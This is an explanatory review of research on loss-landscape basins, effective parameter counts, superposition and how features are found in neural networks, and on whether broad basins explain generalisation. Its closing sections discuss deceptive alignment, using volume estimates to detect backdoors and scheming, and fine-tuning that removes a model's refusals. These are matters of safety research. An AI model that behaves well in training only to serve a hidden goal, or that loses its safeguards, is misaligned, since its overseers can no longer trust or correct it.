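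Dependent activations are the simplest case. Suppose one neuron's activation a₃ equals a₁ + a₂ on every training input, and these three neurons feed three others. Each receiving neuron gets w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃, which stays the same if we add any t to w₁ and w₂ and subtract it from w₃. Each receiving neuron has its own t, so this one dependence frees three parameters and leaves six effective parameters out of nine. In a real network the dependence is never exact, but at loss scale T, a direction counts as absent if the typical size of the activations along it is below about √T.

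This partly connects the August argument to what a layer represents. Other things being equal, a network whose layers span fewer independent directions has fewer effective parameters.

The gradients ∂f/∂pᵢ can also be dependent. Then some combination of the receiving neurons' inputs has no effect on the output, and weight changes that alter only that combination make no difference to second order. One such dependence creates as many flat directions as there are sending neurons. Unlike the flat directions from dependent activations, these may not stay flat at higher order. For example, in f(x) = abx with a = b = 0, changing a has no effect while b is zero, but it does once b is nonzero.

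ReLU neurons have additional free parameters when they fire on exactly the same training inputs. On those inputs they act as a linear layer, so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. A single ReLU neuron has one free parameter of this kind, the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues exploited. A block of s neurons that fire together has s², provided their inputs are linearly independent, so two such neurons have four free parameters instead of the two they would have if they fired on different sets of inputs. A layer whose neurons all fire together adds essentially nothing to the effective parameter count. Broadness therefore depends on how many distinct non-linear operations a network performs and how many independent quantities it represents. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect their list of sources of free parameters to be complete.

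They also argue that modular networks should tend to have broader basins, a question that McDougall and colleagues had left open. Free directions in two separate modules cannot interfere the way a and b do in a²b², so their freedoms add up. Connections between modules remove some of this freedom, by an amount that depends on the logarithm of their strength relative to √T. At T = 10⁻⁴, a connection of strength 0.01 removes no freedom, and two independent connections of strength 0.1 remove as much as one of strength 1. The argument is heuristic and holds the connections fixed, and the paper allows that non-modular solutions might be more common or have lower loss.

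### The Local Interaction Basis

If degeneracy hides a network's features, removing it should reveal them. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested this in a companion paper. Griffin, another author of the August post, was on the team. Their method re-describes each layer's activations in two steps:

1. Centre the activations and find their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Drop the directions with almost no variance and rescale the others to equal variance.
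2. Compute how each feature already found in the next layer responds to each remaining direction, on every data point. Rotate to the directions that best separate these responses (the right singular vectors of the stacked gradients), drop those with almost no effect, and scale the rest by their effect.

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. The team compared it with principal component analysis (PCA) alone. Apart from the centring, PCA is what the August post had proposed for each layer, so the comparison also tests the original idea.

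They first tested a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, trained to add numbers modulo 113. Such networks typically compute sines and cosines of a few frequencies, so the researchers knew what to look for. Across five random seeds, around 14 features in the middle layer appeared irrelevant to the output under PCA, and 3 under the new method. In four of the five seeds, PCA had at least as many leading directions dominated by a single frequency, so the new method's features were no purer. Interactions between features were sparser under the new method in the attention layer for every seed, but in the following layer for only three.

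The method did better on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten classes. Interactions were sparser than under PCA in every layer and for every seed. In each layer a single direction separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. In the last layer, this direction alone separated the two groups nearly as well as the whole network did, scoring 0.932 against 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers set each image's value on the direction to the average for its true group, accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some gain is expected because this gives the network part of the answer, but the result confirms that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

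The method failed on GPT2-small, a language model with 85 million parameters. Its first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, and PCA found the same. The team could make little sense of most of the other directions. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its weaker activations. Interactions were at best slightly sparser than under PCA, and the team found no modules.

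Researchers had met a similar problem on a tiny scale in an earlier experiment on XOR. They assembled a network from three smaller XOR networks and found five large singular values in the covariance matrix of its nine activations, but could not work out what they meant.

### Why superposition breaks the step to features

In the LessWrong discussion of *The Local Interaction Basis*, a reader suspected that saturated softmaxes had blocked the relevant gradients. Bushnaq doubted this because using gradients along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results. His best guess was that "sparse, overcomplete representations really are a thing".

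In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this from polysemanticity, the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Even if features are orthogonal, neurons could be polysemantic because the features don't line up with them, and a rotation would then recover the features. The Local Interaction Basis was a bet that features are arranged this way.

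A layer with two neurons shows how the analysis can fail to identify a network's features under superposition. Suppose the layer represents three features by directions 120° apart, with equal strength and frequency, and that only one is active at a time. Summed over the data, the Gram matrix of the two activations is a multiple of the identity. Its eigenvalues are equal, so any pair of perpendicular directions can serve as the eigenvectors. The analysis therefore reports two features and doesn't reveal the three that the layer represents.

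The three features are still orthogonal in the August post's sense, because no two are ever active on the same input and so their products sum to zero. But the proposed method for finding such features fails here, because a layer with d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions. The effective parameter count is limited in the same way, so the weights leaving this layer have two effective parameters per receiving neuron whether the layer holds two features or three.

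### Later ways of finding features

Sparse autoencoders remove the limit on the number of directions. They are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a much larger dictionary. In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues judged the resulting features easier for people to interpret than those from their own method.

Bushnaq's later work returned to the parameters. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes parameter decomposition as splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with each input needing as few components as possible. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition is a variant especially close to behavioural gradients. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), it looks for sparsely active directions in parameter space by reconstructing gradients from individual examples.

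*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that allows more pieces than a weight matrix has rows or columns, so that it can handle superposition. It tests whether pieces are unnecessary on a given input by removing them in the combinations most likely to damage the output. Applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, it produced mostly interpretable pieces, many of them spread over several attention heads. The team also edited some pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. The method still looks for parameters that can change without affecting behaviour, but it does so one input at a time. The Hessian sums over all inputs, so a rarely used mechanism looks almost flat.

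Other researchers have questioned whether networks need untangling. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in a language model's MLP layers, where it applies most of its non-linear functions, are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata also argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition in image models, but calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentage rough. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once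 in at most about 1% of sampled cases. For instance, one neuron adds "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

The evidence is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components explain AlexNet, an older image classifier, better than its neurons do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one large model raised its loss by only 2.9%, but also that some neurons had genuinely unrelated roles. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same loss budget to 23 models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number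 needed rose about twentyfold.

If these findings hold up, rotating an MLP layer's neurons into orthogonal combinations would mix units that were already meaningful. Superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to interpret directions in GPT2-small's residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream has 768 dimensions, but each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons writing to it, so the neurons' output directions cannot all be orthogonal, even if each neuron has only one function.

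## Does training favour networks that compute fewer things?

An alignment argument built on counting features works only if networks with fewer features have larger basins, training tends to end in larger basins, larger basins generalise better, and all this reveals something about a system's goals. In the comments on McDougall and colleagues' post, a reader asked whether the work might help an AI find values that match human ones. Bushnaq replied that the researchers were "far off from being able to make any concrete claims about selection dynamics", meaning which solutions training reaches, and further still from claims about goals.

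### What an extra feature costs

Bayesian learning gives a precise version of the preference for large basins. It starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings, called the prior, and reweights each setting by how well it predicts n training examples. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right answer, a setting with average loss L gets a weight proportional to e^(−nL). A region's total weight is roughly this factor times the volume of settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's best. That volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. Taking the negative logarithm gives each region a score, and the region with the lowest score gets the most weight:

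nL + λ log n.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 10. With 100 examples the scores are about 33 and 51, so the simpler solution wins because its score is lower. With 1,000 examples they are about 135 and 119, and the more accurate one wins. The preference switches at around 650 examples. If the losses are equal, the simpler solution always wins once there are enough examples, and its advantage grows as n raised to the difference between the coefficients.

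Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this formula in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to rebuild all six from them. Only one input is non-zero at a time. Each input has one bias and two weights, and the weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six arrows form a hexagon.

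| Solution | Inputs represented | Learning coefficient | Effective parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 7 | 14 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the sixth input | 5 | 8.5 | 17 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 8.5 | 17 | 0.0482 |

In the plain pentagon, a negative bias keeps the sixth output at zero, so the sixth input's bias and two weights can vary within some range. The hexagon needs particular values for all three, which raises the coefficient by 3/2. The hexagon represents six features in two dimensions, which is superposition, but the sixth feature still raises the coefficient because it needs its own weights.

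The middle row shows that the coefficient isn't simply a count of features, though. That network represents five inputs and always outputs 1/12 for the sixth. Outputting this constant fixes three parameters, just as representing the input would, so it adds as much to the coefficient.

Chen and colleagues tested which solution Bayesian learning prefers by drawing samples from the reweighted distribution, using ten datasets at each size. The preferred solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon at between 600 and 700 examples, which agrees well with the formula's prediction of about 600. But the model has only 18 parameters, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that in networks with very many parameters, the formula's errors with finite data could be exponentially large.

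### Where gradient descent goes

Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so Chen and colleagues also trained the toy model with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed level for long stretches between sudden drops, and the estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop. Training therefore moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, as Bayesian learning does with more data.

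SGD runs went from four-sided arrangements to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a constant guess. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although Bayesian learning favours the hexagon at 1,000 examples. They point out that a Bayesian switch between two solutions need not occur in training if the solutions are far apart or separated by high loss. Here SGD found networks that compute fewer things than the Bayesian trade-off favours, apparently because of the route it took and not the size of the basin.

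Noise in training may still create a preference for flat regions. Paths of low loss often connect separate solutions, yet training stays near one solution instead of wandering along the path. Di Carlo et al. (2026), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that curvature rises along these paths away from the solutions, and that noise then pushes the network back towards the flatter ends even when the loss hardly changes. Since the push depends on how sharply the loss curves, it should depend on the size of a network's features as well as their number.

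The volume hypothesis can be tested more directly without gradient descent. If volume explains why trained networks generalise, then networks drawn at random from all those that fit the training data should generalise about as well. Peleg and Hein (2024) tried this with up to 32 training examples, and the random networks did worse than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation methods from physics on larger datasets, and in many cases the typical low-loss network did as well as SGD-trained networks or better.

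Pakman and colleagues suspected that the conflict came from the amount of data. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so the volume of a set of solutions is the number of solutions in it. A network with 75,958 such weights has too many settings to list, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. This is a random walk that keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is, and avoids combinations in proportion to that estimate. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the estimates are accurate. For the smallest of their three architectures, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly with the accuracy that gradient descent reached. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

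| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent shrank in most of the comparisons as data increased, which would reconcile the earlier results. At 600 images, gradient descent was still 5 to 14 percentage points ahead, depending on architecture and dataset. Volume explains much of the generalisation here, and the rest comes from something about gradient descent.

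These results provide little direct evidence about feature counting. The networks' weights can only be +1 or −1, so they cannot change by a small amount, and the networks have no curvature or basins in the sense of the August post. Pakman and colleagues also count all the solutions that generalise well, wherever they are, whereas a feature count concerns the breadth of one basin. Hebbar had already named the number of copies as the factor his argument neglected. Pakman and colleagues regard volume as a consequence of a more basic property of common architectures, which is that most of their parameter settings produce simple functions.

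### Do larger basins generalise better?

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose measured the region around a trained network's weights in which its outputs stay almost the same. They moved from the trained weights in random directions until the output probabilities had changed by 0.01 nats on average, then weighted the distances by the distribution used to initialize the weights. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability that randomly initialized weights would fall in that region was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

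Random sampling usually misses the long, flat directions that contribute most of the volume, so the plain estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flat directions more often, using records that the training algorithm already keeps. They could not say how close the improved estimates were to the true volume.

Their main comparison used an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one copy normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images, so that it fitted the training data but generalised badly. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller region, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but its region was larger for much of training. The order reversed after around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on new images fell well behind.

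The measurements fit less well with the idea of counting effective parameters. When Scherlis and Belrose varied T, the permitted change in behaviour, the volume grew roughly as T^(N/2), where N is the number of parameters, which is the rate for a network in which every parameter matters. They suggest that their measure of behaviour, or the weighting by initial distribution, may be responsible. The sampling could also contribute, because almost every random direction has some component along a curved one, and the distance to the edge then grows as √T even if most directions are flat. A volume measured this way can be used to rank two networks without showing how many features either has.

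Poisoning is also an unusual way to make a network generalise badly. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, confirmed that it shrinks basins, even when the wrongly labelled examples amount to only about 3% of the original training set. They then added correctly labelled examples instead. A network trained on all of MNIST also fits any small part of it, so one can measure the network's basin using the loss on that part alone. By this measure, the network trained on all of MNIST had a much smaller basin than one trained only on the small part, but it generalised far better. The results for CIFAR-10 were similar.

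The volume hypothesis claims both that training finds larger basins and that larger basins generalise better. Training on the small dataset did find the larger basins, but they generalised worse. Fan and colleagues conclude that excellent solutions often occupy small basins among many bad solutions, and that more data lets training find them by shrinking the larger basins faster. Training did not always favour large basins either, with exceptions in modular arithmetic and in a task of separating points on a spiral. The relationship between volume and accuracy also depends on what is varied. When Fan and colleagues varied the number of examples per training step instead of the dataset, larger volume went with higher accuracy.

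This is a difficulty for the feature-counting account. A network trained on more digits has presumably learned distinctions that a network trained on a few hundred has not. If extra distinctions shrink the basin, a preference for broad basins will sometimes favour networks that have learned too little.

EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose worked, looked for a link between volume and complexity in untrained networks. Earlier work suggested that random networks with more layers and larger weights compute more complex functions, so their regions should be smaller. The team tried one to five extra layers, five activation functions and a range of weight scales, with 100 random starts for each combination, and did not find the expected pattern. They then trained networks on modular addition. Volume generally fell during training, but it did not predict how well the networks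 learned. Networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked, meaning they began to generalise long after fitting the training data.

### Inputs outside the training set

All of these measurements use inputs similar to the training data, but alignment worries are mostly about what a system will do in situations that did not come up in training. *From SLT to AIT*, which Bushnaq wrote for the interpretability company Goodfire in September 2025, derives a result that covers such situations. It uses ideas from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

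Suppose all programs exactly s bits long are equally likely. If the shortest program with some behaviour takes C bits, there are 2^(s−C) ways to pad it with s − C bits that are never read, and these padded programs make up a fraction 2^(−C) of all the programs. A behaviour that takes 100 bits therefore has about a million times as many versions as one that takes 120. The unused bits create a preference for simplicity without anyone having to add it by hand.

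In a neural network, free parameters play the role of unused bits. Let V₀ be the volume of the allowed parameter space, and let V(θ*, ε) be the volume of the settings that give the same log-probabilities as θ*, to within ε, on every possible input. A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all the settings, so it must give the observed answers at least the probability that the settings near θ* give them, times the share of the space that those settings occupy. Taking logarithms, the learner's total error on n examples, in bits, satisfies

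total error ≤ error of θ* + nε + log₂(V₀ / V(θ*, ε)).

If some network with a large volume predicts well, the learner will soon predict almost as well. The inputs need not come from a fixed distribution, so this bound still holds when conditions become very different from those in training.

The drawback of this bound is that its volume includes only networks that agree on every possible input. Singular learning theory requires agreement only on average over the training distribution, and the Hessian depends only on the training examples. In the earlier example of a cosine that equals a constant on every training input, the Hessian has a flat direction. The volume in this bound would not count that direction as free if the network could receive other inputs. A broad basin on the training data may therefore contain networks that behave quite differently after deployment. Bushnaq notes that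 one may leave out inputs that the network will certainly never receive, which tightens the bound.

Bushnaq thinks that, for neural network architectures in general, a behaviour with a short program probably does not always have a large volume. The padding argument needs unused parameters to be completely free, and they rarely are. For example, a ReLU neuron that a solution does not need can stay off if its bias is very negative, but this restricts the bias, and the neuron's incoming weights must stay small enough not to switch it on. Bushnaq tried to prove a version of the link between short programs and large volumes for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but did not succeed.

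### Skalse's polynomial

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, had made a related objection with a deliberately artificial learner:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Skalse's example has one training point, with input 1 and output 1. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit it, and most people would call the constant simpler. But the constant needs five parameters whose product is 1, while x⁴ uses one parameter and leaves the long products at zero, where their parameters can vary in many ways without changing the function. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient and that training favours the more complex function.

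The example does not quite work as stated. When functions are compared over a whole range of inputs, each of the five terms adds 1/2 to the coefficient whether its product is zero or not, as a²b² does. Both solutions therefore have a coefficient of 5/2. The function x⁴ does occupy more volume at low loss, but only by a factor that is a power of log(1/T). Skalse's point does hold for a simpler learner, f(x) = ax⁴ + b³. There the coefficient of x⁴ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, because b enters the loss as b⁶, while the coefficient of the constant function 1 is 1.

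Whether a low coefficient means a simple function depends on the parameter-function map, the rule by which an architecture turns parameters into functions. Skalse argues that singular learning theory's theorems show only that a learner does well by the standards of its own prior, and that a separate argument is needed to show that this prior suits real problems.

Daniel Murfet, who worked on the toy model with Chen, largely agreed. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but did not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Another commenter argued that the polynomial is misleading because its symmetries are the same everywhere, whereas neural networks also have freedoms that appear only when the function is simple. For example, if a ReLU network's function is a line made of several pieces and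 two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function. Skalse accepted that low coefficients probably do go with simplicity in neural networks, but as an additional fact about those networks rather than a consequence of the theory.

Counting features is one attempt to provide such a fact. The free parameters Bushnaq and colleagues listed in 2024 come from layers, weights and activation functions, and the polynomial has none of these.

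### Simplicity and deception

The argument in Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) depends heavily on what training favours. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it understands that this serves some other goal. Hubinger says that researchers understand inductive biases poorly, so he analyses two scenarios, one where the outcome depends strongly on the order of learning and one where it doesn't. Counting the features in the finished network is mainly relevant to the second scenario.

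In that scenario, according to *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, Hubinger divides a model's complexity between its picture of the world, its method of planning and its goal, and argues that the goal accounts for the difference in complexity between deceptive and genuinely aligned models. He concludes that deceptive models are simpler, so a bias towards simplicity favours them. The summary calls the claims somewhat speculative. One objection is that a deceptive model still has to represent the training objective in full to perform well on it, so a simpler goal may not reduce its total complexity much.

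Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of this kind are often vague about what simplicity means and in what sense SGD selects for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. One could at least estimate an effective parameter count in an actual network, and it has a known connection to volume.

But a count of features may rank networks differently from code length. A program can repeat a step a hundred times with almost no extra code, while a network that passes its input once through a fixed series of layers needs separate weights for each repetition. The distillation also describes deceptive models as slower and more demanding of computation than aligned ones. If the extra computation needs extra weights, a count of features could favour the aligned model even though code length favours the deceptive one. The derivation of August 2022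 cannot show which effect is larger, so that has to be tested empirically.

The same uncertainty affects whether volume estimates can help to detect backdoors and scheming, as Scherlis and Belrose hope they eventually will. Their poisoned image classifier had a smaller volume than the normal one even when measured on ordinary training images, on which the two behaved alike. A deceptive model might also have an unusually small volume if deception adds complexity. If Hubinger is right that deception is simpler, its volume would be unusually large, and a search for small volumes would miss it.

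So far, researchers have used basins in language models to study how easily a model loses good behaviour, not why it acquired it. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that basins widen as models grow. But fine-tuning on harmful examples does not move the weights in one of the many directions that preserve good behaviour, and ten steps of it broke one model's refusals while leaving its other abilities intact.
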